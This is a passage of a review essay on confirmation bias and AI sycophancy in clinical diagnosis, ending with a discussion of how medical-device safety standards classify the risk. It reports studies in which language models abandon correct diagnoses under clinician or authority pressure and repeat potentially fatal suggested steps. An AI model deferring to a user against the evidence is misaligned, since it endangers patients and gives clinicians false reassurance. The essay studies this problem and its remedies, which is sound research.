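Rosbach and colleagues conclude that an AI's agreement with a mistaken expert triggers confirmation bias. The results point that way, but less strongly than the table suggests. When two estimates are close together, a statistical model cannot easily separate their effects on the final answer. The confidence scores compare different images, and the experts may have been surer about the images on which the AI's estimate was close to theirs. The analysis also excluded every case in which the expert ended up near the truth, so it cannot show how often agreement prevented a correction.

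The experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images. Under this time pressure, they relied on the AI more overall, but their reliance depended slightly less on whether its estimate was close to theirs. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen the bias. They suggest that people in a hurry may accept advice whether or not it matches their own view, which would be automation bias.

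The tumour study built on an earlier one about triage in mental health care. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases and recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted a recommendation more and were more willing to accept it when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgement. Participants reported how likely they were to accept a recommendation, so the finding is about attitudes to advice, not the accuracy of final decisions.

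Clinicians can reasonably prefer advice that agrees with them. A clinician who is usually right should expect matching advice to be right more often than conflicting advice. Whether clinicians favor matching advice too much depends on how much more often it is right.

### What agreement is worth

A system's agreement is weaker evidence that a diagnosis is right when the system sometimes repeats the clinician's diagnosis, as the earlier pneumonia example showed. Counting patients also shows how many of the clinician's mistakes such a system leaves unchallenged. In an invented example, a clinician sees 400 patients, each of whom has either pneumonia or an embolism, and diagnoses 300 of them correctly (75%). A system that never sees the clinician's opinion is right 85% of the time.

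1. Among the 300 patients the clinician got right, the system is right about 85%, so the two agree on 255.
2. Among the 100 patients the clinician got wrong, the system is wrong about 15%. With only two possible diagnoses, two wrong answers must match, so they agree on 15.
3. They agree on 270 patients in total, and the clinician is right about 255 of them, or 94%.

Now suppose that the system copies the clinician's diagnosis in 80% of cases and judges independently in the rest.

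1. Among the 300 correct diagnoses, it copies 240. It judges the other 60 itself and gets 51 right, so the two agree on 291.
2. Among the 100 wrong diagnoses, it copies 80. It judges the other 20 itself and gets 3 wrong, so they agree on 83.
3. They agree on 374 patients, and the clinician is right about 291 of them, or 78%.

Agreement with the independent system raised the chance that the clinician was right from 75% to 94%. Agreement with the copying system raised it by only three points. If *p* is the clinician's accuracy, *q* the system's accuracy when it judges independently and *c* the share of cases it copies, the general formula is:

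P(clinician right | agreement) = *p*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*] / {*p*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*] + (1 − *p*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)]}

Agreement also loses value when a system doesn't copy anyone but tends to misdiagnose the same patients as the clinician. Suppose it still makes 60 errors in 400 patients, but 40 of them, instead of 15, are on patients the clinician also misdiagnosed. The two then agree on 280 correct diagnoses and 40 wrong ones.

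| System | Agree and both right | Agree and both wrong | Clinician right after agreement | Clinician's 100 errors that the system contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 255 | 15 | 94% | 85 |
| Misled by many of the same patients | 280 | 40 | 88% | 60 |
| Copies in 80% of cases | 291 | 83 | 78% | 17 |

The last column is the most important for a system meant to catch mistakes. The copying system contradicts 17 of the clinician's errors, a fifth as many as the independent one. Disagreements are much rarer with the copying system, but a clinician might not notice the loss because they remain just as informative. With either system, the clinician is wrong in 65% of disagreements.

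In the example, the independent system's advice is right 94% of the time when it matches the clinician's diagnosis and 65% of the time when it doesn't. A rational clinician would therefore accept matching advice more readily, so that pattern in the triage study does not by itself establish confirmation bias.

Real image classifiers are closer to the first row than the last. In Maron and colleagues' study, dermatologists alone were right 65% of the time and the classifier 82%. If their errors had been independent, a shared answer would have been right 89% of the time. The actual figure was about 87%, since they agreed in 63% of cases and were both right in 55%. In the melanoma data from Wies and colleagues, clinicians alone were right 66% of the time, and in 85% of the cases where the AI agreed with them. So it is reasonable on average for clinicians to become more confident when the AI agrees,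 but they have no way of knowing which agreements are mistaken.

### When the same clue misleads both

Some shared errors come from the case itself. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a 2026 preprint by Nadkarni and Omar, describes 100 short cases, each with one most probable diagnosis. A second version of each case adds a detail that suggests a less probable one. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, cough and muscle aches for five days, most likely from a common respiratory infection. The second version adds that he returned from Nigeria a week ago, which suggests malaria.

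Forty-seven clinicians and medical students answered questions based on 21 of the cases, as did 22 language models. Without the detail, the clinicians chose the less probable diagnosis in 2.0% of responses and the models in 1.4%. With it, the clinicians chose it in 27.8% and the models in 84.9%. The three strongest models did so in 59.4%.

Nobody in this experiment saw anyone else's answer, but the published rates allow a rough estimate of how informative agreement would have been. When the misleading detail was present, clinicians were right 54.6% of the time and models 12.4%. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, a clinician and a model would agree on the right diagnosis in about 7% of cases and on the misleading one in about 24%. A matching answer would then be evidence that the clinician was wrong. With the three strongest models, the figures would be about 21% and 17%, so agreement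 would be almost no evidence either way.

Nadkarni and Omar selected these cases for their potential to mislead, so the rates don't describe ordinary patients. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes, and models may do better in normal use. When told to consider how common each disease is, the strongest models chose the misleading diagnosis in 26% of all 100 cases, down from 51%. The scoring is also debatable. A doctor whose patient has a fever after a trip to Nigeria should test for malaria even if a cold is more likely, but the models had to name only the most probable diagnosis.

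Models may share human weaknesses because they learn from what people have written. Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier proposed this explanation and tested models on ten well-known biases, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. Other weaknesses should lead to disagreement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes how a system trained on few examples of a rare condition tends to favour the common one, whereas people often give too little weight to how common a condition is. A person who overdiagnoses a rare disease and a system that underdiagnoses it will tend to disagree.

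### From confidence to the patient

Extra confidence can change a patient's care even when the diagnosis stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a physician orders a scan whenever the chance of an embolism is above 10%, and first estimates that chance at 25%. Agreement from the independent system in the earlier example lowers the estimate to about 6%, so the physician can skip the scan under that rule. Agreement from the copying system lowers it only to 22%, so the physician should still order the scan. A physician who mistakes the copying system for an independent one will lower the estimate to about 6% and skip a scan that the rule requires.

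Rosenbacke's interviews offer the most direct evidence that clinicians stop checking their answers once the AI agrees. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, and one remarked, "I don't change where I'm already correct", although the physician knew only that the AI agreed. When the explanations appeared, the physicians compared the AI's ranking of risk factors with their own, but they almost always did so only for children on whom they and the AI had disagreed. Only one of the eleven went back to cases of agreement, and that physician changed two answers, one for the better and one for the worse.

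Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM*, a guide for the National Health Service, also warns that clinicians may accept AI output uncritically because it fits their intuition, which can give "inappropriate reassurance" when the system is working outside the conditions in which it is reliable. Research on doctors working without AI also suggests that a one-sided search leads to mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which 13% of psychiatrists looked mainly for information that supported their first diagnosis, which made them more likely to reach a wrong one.

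Harm to patients is still an inference from these findings. The experiments measured whether clinicians accepted advice and how confident they felt, but none followed patients, and most gave clinicians no way to order another test. A more direct experiment would take clinicians who had just made a wrong diagnosis, show a random half an AI answer that matched theirs and the other half nothing, and record which further tests each group ordered.

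## Do language models defer to the clinician's diagnosis?

Most of the language models that researchers have tested change their answers towards the clinician's view, but by very different amounts. Some drop a correct diagnosis in response to almost any argument, while others barely change their answers even when the clinician is right.

### The same cases with and without a clinician's opinion

The most detailed evidence comes from the content-steering study by Lopez and colleagues. They used 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, difficult cases that the journal prints alongside an expert discussion, and removed the discussion. They then gave the cases to 21 variants of eight models. Variants of the same model differed in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each variant worked on each case under three conditions:

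1. The model received only the case.
2. It also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and sensible next steps.
3. It received a misleading version of that input. The researchers had deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

Whenever clinician input was present, the instructions told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

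If the woman with the clot had been one of the cases, the expert's list might have been "pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, lung cancer" and the misleading one "pneumonia, lung cancer". The misleading list leaves out the embolism but doesn't rule it out.

The models' answers moved towards the clinician's despite the instruction. With the case alone, 65.8% of runs shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list. Some overlap is expected, since competent readers of the same case will think of many of the same diseases. After the models had seen the list, the share rose to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

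Expert input increased the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis in all 21 variants, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading input reduced the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 variants. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 points for LLaMA-3.3-70B, but did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning.

Even when the average loss is small, the model can omit the correct diagnosis almost every time in a few cases. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o notes that real clinicians had written in the trial by Everett and colleagues, including 25 notes, across five cases, that lacked the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o still listed the correct diagnosis in every run for three of those cases, but the share of runs in which it did so fell from 100% to 77.5% for the fourth and from 90% to 2.2% for the fifth.

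### Why the gain and the loss do not cancel out

A model could have improved after expert input without any reasoning, by copying the expert's list, which always included the correct diagnosis. Some of the results fit this explanation. The standard version of Qwen3-80B had the largest increase in overlap with the expert's list (48.5 points) and the largest gain in including the correct diagnosis (44.2 points). Variants of Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest increases, at about 11 and 9 points.

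Copying probably doesn't explain everything. Weaker models had more to learn from an expert, which could produce the same pattern. All 21 variants also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often after expert input, and copying a list would not show a model which diagnosis to rank first unless the list's order indicated it. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could take the diagnoses on the expert's list that each model had missed when working alone, and check whether it added the correct one more often than the wrong ones.

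For a clinician, the accuracy a model loses when given a list without the correct diagnosis matters more than the accuracy it gains from a list that includes it. An expert who has already listed embolism learns little when the model lists it too. A physician who has missed it needs the model to supply it, and misleading input makes that less likely. GPT-5 without reasoning listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own, but in only 65.1% when given a list that lacked it, so a physician who shared such a list first would lose the missing diagnosis about one time in ten. Subtracting the 5.4-point loss from the 20.4-point gain would therefore misrepresent the benefit.

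### Repeating dangerous suggestions

The misleading input also contained 246 next steps that could harm the patient. Clinicians rated each step on a World Health Organization scale, from mild harm to death. The table gives the share of these steps that each model repeated in at least one of 20 runs.

| Model | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
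| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 91.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |
| Average of all 21 variants | 58.4% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 32.1% |

Fourteen of the variants repeated fewer steps as the potential harm increased, so most models were at least somewhat selective. The published percentages imply that only 27 steps were in the "death" category, so a single step changes a model's result in that category by almost four percentage points.

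These rates overstate how often a clinician's own input would lead a model to suggest a harmful step. A clinician usually runs a model once, not 20 times, and the model may suggest some of these steps even without the misleading input. When Lopez and colleagues compared single runs, adding the misleading input raised GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps by 34.2 points. It raised the overlap for the Gemini 3 Pro variants by no more than about half a point, so most of the harmful steps in Gemini's row are probably ones it sometimes suggests anyway.

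### Corrigibility and resilience

A clinician may also argue with the model after it has answered. To test how models respond, Lopez and colleagues asked each one to choose one final diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if it was right, giving five reasons each time. Corrigibility is the share of wrong diagnoses that the model corrected, and resilience is the share of correct ones that it kept.

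An ideal model would score 100% on both measures, but models with high corrigibility often had low resilience. GPT-4o accepted every correct argument and 97.0% of the wrong ones. The GPT-5 variants that reasoned before answering accepted 5.6% to 7.3% of the wrong arguments, but only about 27% of the correct ones.

Which behaviour is better depends on how often the clinician is right. If one of the two is right in every disagreement, and the clinician is right in a share *r* of them, the model's final answer will be correct this often:

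accuracy after the argument = *r* × corrigibility + (1 − *r*) × resilience

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Accuracy if *r* = 20% | Accuracy if *r* = 50% | Accuracy if *r* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3.0% | 22% | 52% | 81% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 61% | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9% | 93.4% | 77% | 53% | 28% |

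GPT-4o ends up about as accurate as the person arguing with it, so it provides almost no check on that person. Extra reasoning made GPT-5 better at sticking to a correct diagnosis, but the version without reasoning would do better overall whenever the clinician is right in more than about 40% of disagreements. That threshold is reliable only if the rates from these cases and arguments apply elsewhere.

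Most models took the content of an argument into account. In 20 of the 21 variants, a plausible wrong diagnosis was more persuasive than one the test results contradicted. GPT-4o still gave up a correct diagnosis 78.5% of the time for one that no expert would have listed.

When the clinician gave reasons for a different diagnosis, one model deferred more often and another less often. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons, and in 16.5% when the clinician only named another disease. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the correct diagnosis in 42.9% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and in 73.9% when the clinician gave none. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine explicit reasoning more critically but treat a bare statement as an authoritative judgement, though they did not test this.

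### Stated doubt, repeated runs and more reasoning

Lopez and colleagues also tried remedies that a hospital could apply without retraining a model.

One way to reduce deference was to express doubt about the clinician's input. The researchers tested three prompts that did this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first placed a statement before the notes saying that the clinician was not confident in them, the second told the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician prone to mistakes, and the third did both. All three restored the correct diagnoses that misleading input had removed from the models' lists, while preserving the benefit of expert input. A hospital could therefore add the statement automatically, even when the physician is overconfident.

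The prompts had less effect on which diagnosis the models ranked first. GPT-5 and Gemini put the correct diagnosis back on their lists, but seldom at the top. GPT-5 also continued to repeat potentially fatal steps. It repeated 40.7% of them in at least one run without the prompts, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

The researchers also tested majority voting, running the same case 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of severe ones from 41.0% to 9.7%. It also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

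Those reductions exaggerate the benefit in ordinary use, because the "before" figures count a step that appears in even one of 20 runs. A clinician who runs the model once would have only a 5% chance of seeing a step that appears in just one of the 20. Voting can even make a harmful step more likely to appear. If the step is in 12 of 20 runs, a single run has a 60% chance of showing it, but the combined output will always include it. After voting, GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps, and LLaMA-3.3-70B repeated 33.3%. All 20 runs use the same misleading notes, so they often copy the same steps.

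Reasoning longer before answering helped some models. It reduced GPT-5's loss after misleading input from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, but also made the model harder to correct. The reasoning version of Qwen3-80B lost 3.9 points, compared with 11.7 for the standard version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern. Longer reasoning can also include second-guessing as well as checking, and in *Why LLMs Give In*, models that reconsidered their earlier answer were more likely to abandon it.

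### Pressure that contains no new evidence

In other 2026 experiments, the user disagreed but added no facts about the patient. Kim and colleagues challenged ten models four times each. The user first expressed mild confusion, then restated a misconception, offered a personal counterexample, and questioned whether an AI could be trusted. The user never claimed to be a clinician, so the results measure how models respond to anyone who disagrees.

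The researchers used 897 case reports, which require an open-ended diagnosis, and 1,000 questions about research abstracts, which require a "yes", "no" or "maybe". The table shows the share of answers that the model kept through all four challenges.

| Models | Case reports | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (three models) | 81–94% | 35–50% |
| OpenAI reasoning models (three) | 83–85% | 12–17% |
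| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | 39–49% | 8–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 5–16% | 14–16% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that short answers are easier to overturn because each challenge bears directly on one of a few options, whereas an open-ended answer lets the model qualify and defend its position. The scoring may also contribute, because a change from "yes" to "maybe" on the research questions counted as giving in, while a model could express similar doubt about a diagnosis without changing it.

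The Claude models gave up more than half of their diagnoses at the first expression of confusion. The researchers ran them without extended reasoning and limited replies to 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), which may have hurt their results. Even so, the result is consistent with the study by Lopez and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weak against bare assertions but lost only about three points when given a misleading list. A model can therefore resist misleading content fairly well and still give way when someone objects, so the two need separate tests.

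Kim and colleagues also found that most models abandoned correct answers to the research questions more often than incorrect ones. GPT-5 changed 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its incorrect ones. The researchers interpret this as misplaced confidence, but they also noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it. If many of the wrong first answers were "maybe", the models would change them less often simply because a hedged answer is hard to dispute.

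Xiao and colleagues compared the effects of different kinds of pressure on language models in a test called MED-STRESS. They selected 800 medical questions that three strong models had all answered correctly, so that failures would reflect instability rather than lack of knowledge. Nine models then answered the questions and faced three rounds of escalating pressure. GPT-4o's results varied greatly with the type of pressure.

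| Pressure on GPT-4o | Correct answers lost by the third round |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests to check the answer | 16.2% |
| Claims that another answer would be safer | 58.1% |
| Plausible but wrong physiological arguments | 63.1% |
| A "Chief of Medicine" who disagrees | 96.2% |

Medical knowledge did not predict how stable a model's answers were under pressure. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had some of the highest initial scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept far more of their correct answers. Size did not guarantee stability either, since the smaller of two Qwen3 models was more stable.

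Xiao and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples in which a model keeps a correct diagnosis under pressure and explains why. The share of correct answers it kept under pressure rose from 1.6% to 99.8%. Training on good medical reasoning alone raised the share only to 6.4%, so most of the gain came from the examples of pressure. However, when given valid evidence against a wrong answer, the model trained on these examples corrected itself in only 59.7% of cases. With a rival training method, Llama corrected 98.0% of its wrong answers but kept only 11.2% of its correct ones. The trade-off between corrigibility and resilience therefore appears in training as well as in comparisons of finished models.

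### The speaker's status and reasons

Who expresses the opinion also matters. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then presented each model with a wrong diagnosis attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. Every model was less accurate when the diagnosis was attributed to clinicians rather than neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points.

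The two prompts also differed in other wording. When the researchers changed only the description of the speaker, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 64.9% for a clinician and 71.8% for a neighbour, a gap of about 7 points. The gap in the main experiment was about 14 points, so the speaker's status probably accounts for only about half of that larger gap.

On the exam-style questions in the set, the gap was 20 to 38 points for the four models with specialist medical training and 5 to 15 points for the three general-purpose models. Medical training may teach a model to give clinicians' opinions more weight, but it does not seem to make it more compliant with everyone. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, a study of deference to patients, a medically trained version of Google's Gemma changed its leading diagnosis less often than the original.

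Deferring to a physician's diagnosis makes a model less useful as a check on that diagnosis, even when the deference is reasonable. Physicians are right more often than neighbours, so giving their opinions more weight can make the model's answer more accurate. But a physician who asks for a second opinion already knows their own. If the model's answer partly reflects that opinion, a physician who gives weight to the answer counts the same opinion twice. The physician can avoid this if the model gives an answer based on the findings alone.

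*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* tested finer differences in status, using 308 multiple-choice questions and three models. It also gives some evidence on newer models, which matters because companies have since replaced most of the models in the studies above. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 80.8% of the questions correctly with no outside opinion, 80.2% when the prompt included a wrong answer from an attending physician, and 74.9% when the same wrong answer came from a specialist in the field. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a much older model, fell from 71.4% to 64.9% after a specialist's wrong answer, so the newer model was more accurate but lost nearly as much.

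A claimed track record had a larger effect. Without one, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 1.6% of its correct answers when a physician wrongly disagreed, and accepted 32.2% of valid corrections. Those figures rose to 11.1% and 69.5% when the prompt stated, without showing the cases, that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases and the model wrong in all nine.

GPT-4o was also more likely to abandon a correct answer when more physicians disagreed with it. It changed 1.4% of its correct answers when one physician named a wrong answer, and 22.0% when three physicians agreed on one. Telling the model that current guidelines supported its original answer reduced the figure for three physicians to 0.7%. This may not be a reliable remedy, because the model had no means of checking the guidelines, and a false claim about them might be just as effective at making it switch to a wrong answer.

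The study also gave GPT-4o fabricated clinical arguments for wrong answers, which raised the share of correct answers it abandoned from 1.2% to 31.2%. *Why LLMs Give In*, which tested five other models across 1.2 million trials, found the opposite effect when the challenge came after the model had answered. Models abandoned their answers after 8.7% of unsupported challenges, but after only 5.7% of those that cited several fabricated sources. The two studies used different kinds of support, since a clinical argument explains the patient's findings, whereas an invented guideline only appeals to authority. They also tested different models, and models can respond to reasons in opposite ways, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

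Other results also depend heavily on the experiment. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4o abandoned 96% of its correct answers under pressure from the Chief of Medicine. In the persuasion study, it changed only 8.3% of its answers at any point when a senior physician told it ten times that it was wrong. Xiao and colleagues adapted their pressure to the model's replies and made it stronger each time, while the persuasion study repeated one unchanged message that named no alternative. The questions matter too. In *Why LLMs Give In*, the tendency to yield varied more between medical questions than between models. A model's sycophancy rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions and script used to measure it.

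Giving a model the right answer does not fully prevent it from backing down when challenged. In some trials of *Why LLMs Give In*, the instructions contained the verified answer, as they might if the software had retrieved it from a reliable reference. The models still gave up 6.3% of their correct answers, compared with 7.8% when the instructions did not contain the verified answer.

### Models that read images

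A model given a scan and a physician's comment can defer to the comment and disregard the scan. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 2,122 medical images, each with a multiple-choice question and a wrong suggestion from a patient, medical student or physician. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the suggested wrong answer 46.0% of the time, the lowest rate among the commercial models, and GPT-4.1 did so 59.2% of the time. Two of the four specialist medical models did so more than 97% of the time.

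Two features of the experiment inflate these rates. The researchers kept only prompts that had misled models in preliminary trials. They also counted every answer that matched the wrong suggestion, although a model might have given some of those answers anyway. GPT-4.1 misread about a third of the images even without a suggestion.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are more susceptible to apparent authority, but GPT-4.1's results do not fit this conclusion well. It adopted wrong answers from physicians 55% of the time, from patients 59% and from medical students 63%, averaged over the three prompt types for each role. Some of the student prompts appealed to textbooks or senior doctors, so the authority cited may have mattered more than the speaker's role.

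*To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026) reports a further trade-off in six small image models. The models least prone to hallucination (producing content the image does not support) were the most likely to give in to pressure. The model most resistant to pressure hallucinated more than any of the medical models. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason to measure both problems before choosing a system.

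### Is training on human preferences the cause?

Researchers commonly attribute sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) notes. In this method, a preference model learns to predict which of two responses people will choose, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. If raters even slightly prefer responses that agree with the user, the language model can therefore learn to agree.

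Some evidence supports each part of this account. *The Patient Is Always Right?* cites earlier research that found preference models reward sycophantic answers. *Why LLMs Give In* cites work suggesting that training a model to be warmer or more agreeable increases sycophancy. These findings come mostly from general conversation. They show that such training can produce sycophancy, but they do not establish how much of a medical model's deference it explains.

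The medical studies add little direct evidence about what causes models to defer. Lopez and colleagues blame training that companies designed for consumer products, and Kim and colleagues call feedback training a partial cause, but both groups tested finished models and did not vary the training. Their results do suggest that training choices matter. The standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3-80B are closely related, yet a plausible wrong argument led the standard version to change 74.6% of its correct diagnoses and the reasoning version to change only 6.6%. That difference could come from the training or from the extra reasoning at the time of the answer. Xiao and colleagues showed that further training can almost eliminate the behaviour in a small model, but this does not show what originally caused it.

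Preference training alone also does not readily explain why a model defers more to a specialist than to a medical student. The model may have learned to do so from ordinary text, in which people usually defer to specialists, or it may be treating seniority as evidence of accuracy. Researchers could test the effect of preference training more directly by training copies of one base model with and without human preference data, then giving every copy the same cases, once without a diagnosis and once with a clinician's wrong diagnosis.

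## Which terms do clinical safety standards use?

If a company finds that its AI assistant repeats clinicians' wrong diagnoses, it must record the problem in its safety documents, and a hospital that deploys the assistant may have to as well. The main safety standards do not define "sycophancy" or "content steering". Their basic terms predate language models and describe how any product, such as a syringe pump or a sepsis score, could injure someone.

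Most of these terms come from two international standards. ISO 14971 covers how medical device manufacturers manage risk, and IEC 62366-1 covers how they design and test devices for usability. Both apply to software that counts as a medical device.

### From hazard to harm

In ISO 14971, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. *Harm* is injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. If a nurse touches the bare wire of a frayed power cable, the electric current is the hazard, the contact with the wire is the hazardous situation, and the shock is the harm.

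With decision support, the hazard is usually wrong or missing information. If an image reader misleads the physician about the woman with the clot, the chain runs like this:

1. The image reader labels the hazy patch "pneumonia likely", although a clot caused it. This output is the hazard.
2. The physician reads the label and drops the plan for an arterial scan.
3. The woman lies on a ward with an untreated embolism that nobody is looking for. This is the hazardous situation.
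4. A second clot reaches her lungs and she collapses. This is the harm.

She might recover even if nobody found the clot, but she would still have been in a hazardous situation. Most of the experiments on overreliance stopped at the second step.

*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Manufacturers often split the probability into the chance that the hazardous situation arises (P₁) and the chance that it then leads to harm (P₂), and multiply the two.

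ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to look for hazards in both normal and fault conditions. CEN (2026), the European standards committee, restates this requirement in a final draft of guidance on machine learning. A language model can adopt a physician's diagnosis without crashing or losing its connection, so an analyst who lists only malfunctions will miss the problem.

### Misuse, use error and abnormal use

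*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use, deliberate or accidental, that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. An example is a ward asking for diagnoses from an assistant sold for drafting discharge letters. CEN's draft emphasises that foreseeable misuse includes use error, for example when the user cannot see how a system works.

In IEC 62366-1, a *use error* is something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. Calling something a use error does not mean the user is to blame, since a confusing screen or too little time for the task can cause one. A device malfunction that produces an unexpected result is not a use error.

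*Abnormal use* is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer could not reasonably do more to control through interface design. Sabotage is the clearest example. It would probably also be abnormal use for a physician to install a script that ticks "I have reviewed the image" for every patient.

Whether overreliance is a use error depends on what the manufacturer intended the user to do. If the instructions tell the physician to compare the image reader's label with the X-ray, accepting the label without looking at the X-ray is a use error. But if the company sells the product as a way to avoid that comparison, the physician has used it as intended, and the failure is a device failure. Moray and Inagaki raised the same problem about complacency.

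Whether overreliance counts as abnormal use affects who has to act. A manufacturer that classed it as abnormal use would be claiming that no further change to the interface could reasonably prevent it. That claim would be hard to defend because overreliance is common enough to be predictable. In the CORA study, dermatology physicians gave up about a third of the correct answers that the assistant contradicted.

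IEC 62366-1 also models how use errors arise. The user perceives the device's output, interprets it, and acts, and the action goes back into the device as input. EMPIANA's *UUX für AI-fähige Medizinprodukte* (2026), a set of German slides on usability, applies this loop to AI devices and lists decision support with a language model as a case in which a person and an AI work out a result interactively. In the pneumonia case, the physician correctly perceives the output "pneumonia" but misinterprets it, mistaking a repetition of their own opinion for a second opinion. The loop also includes the earlier step in which the physician typed that opinion into the device. Typing an honest working diagnosis is not an error, so an analyst who looks only for user errors will miss that step.

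| Term | Can it hold overreliance? | Can it hold a system's undue agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | No. Overreliance is a response to a hazard | Yes. The repeated wrong diagnosis is a potential source of harm |
| Hazardous situation | No, but overreliance can lead to one | No, but undue agreement can lead to one |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Yes, for example when staff let an advisory tool decide | Only if an unintended use provokes it |
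| Use error | Yes, if the user skips a check the manufacturer intended | No. The user did nothing wrong by stating a diagnosis |
| Abnormal use | Rarely, and only if it is deliberate | No |

So undue agreement counts as a "hazard" in this scheme, but that term covers almost anything and gives nobody a reason to look for this problem in particular. The British Standards Institution (BSI) guide *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) says in its introduction that to manage a risk "one has to be aware that the risk exists". It adds that manufacturers of AI devices often lack experience with similar products, which is how people usually learn what can go wrong.

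### Overtrust and its four causes

BSI wrote that guide with the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American body that publishes the same text under the name TIR34971. The guide explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning and adds no requirements to it. The US Food and Drug Administration had already recognised an earlier version as a consensus standard, according to *AI in imaging*.

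The guide has a name for the human side of the problem. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023), a summary from a company that sells quality-management software, describes *overtrust* as users becoming so confident in a technology that they depend on it too much and trust it even when circumstances call for scepticism. It gives four situations in which this can happen:

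- Users have too much confidence in the application's ability.
- They think the risks are lower than they are, and delegate to the application.
- They have a heavy workload and no time to do the task themselves or check the result.
- They have little confidence in their own ability and defer to the application.

The list agrees fairly well with human-factors research, particularly on workload. The guide also usefully treats overtrust as a characteristic related to safety, alongside poor data and weak security. A manufacturer following it therefore has to consider overtrust while analysing the device, before anyone writes a training course.

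However, all four causes concern the user. The physician who typed "58-year-old woman with pneumonia" did not delegate the diagnosis and was confident in it, which is close to the opposite of the fourth cause. A manufacturer could check for all four causes, find that its users are sensibly sceptical, and still not learn that the product agrees with them when they are wrong.

According to Greenlight Guru's guide, manufacturers considering intended use may need to ask how strongly the software's information influences the user. An analyst could bring the issue to light by also asking how strongly the user's information influences the software.

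### The 2026 specification leaves out language models

BSI and AAMI always hoped that their guide would become the basis for international guidance, according to BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023). It did in June 2026, when ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which covers machine learning in medical devices but excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI.

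The scope of ISO's *Medical devices* did not contain this exclusion in the draft that went to a vote in August 2025. The exclusion appears in the second draft, which went to a vote in February 2026, and in the published version.

NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a commentary from a testing and certification organisation, calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky". Language models are machine-learning models by the specification's own definition, and it is hard to tell whether the exclusion covers some products. For example, a language model that reads the emergency notes but can return only "embolism risk high" or "embolism risk low" behaves like an ordinary classifier. According to NSF, manufacturers of such products will have to decide for themselves whether the exclusion applies and justify the decision in their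 risk files.

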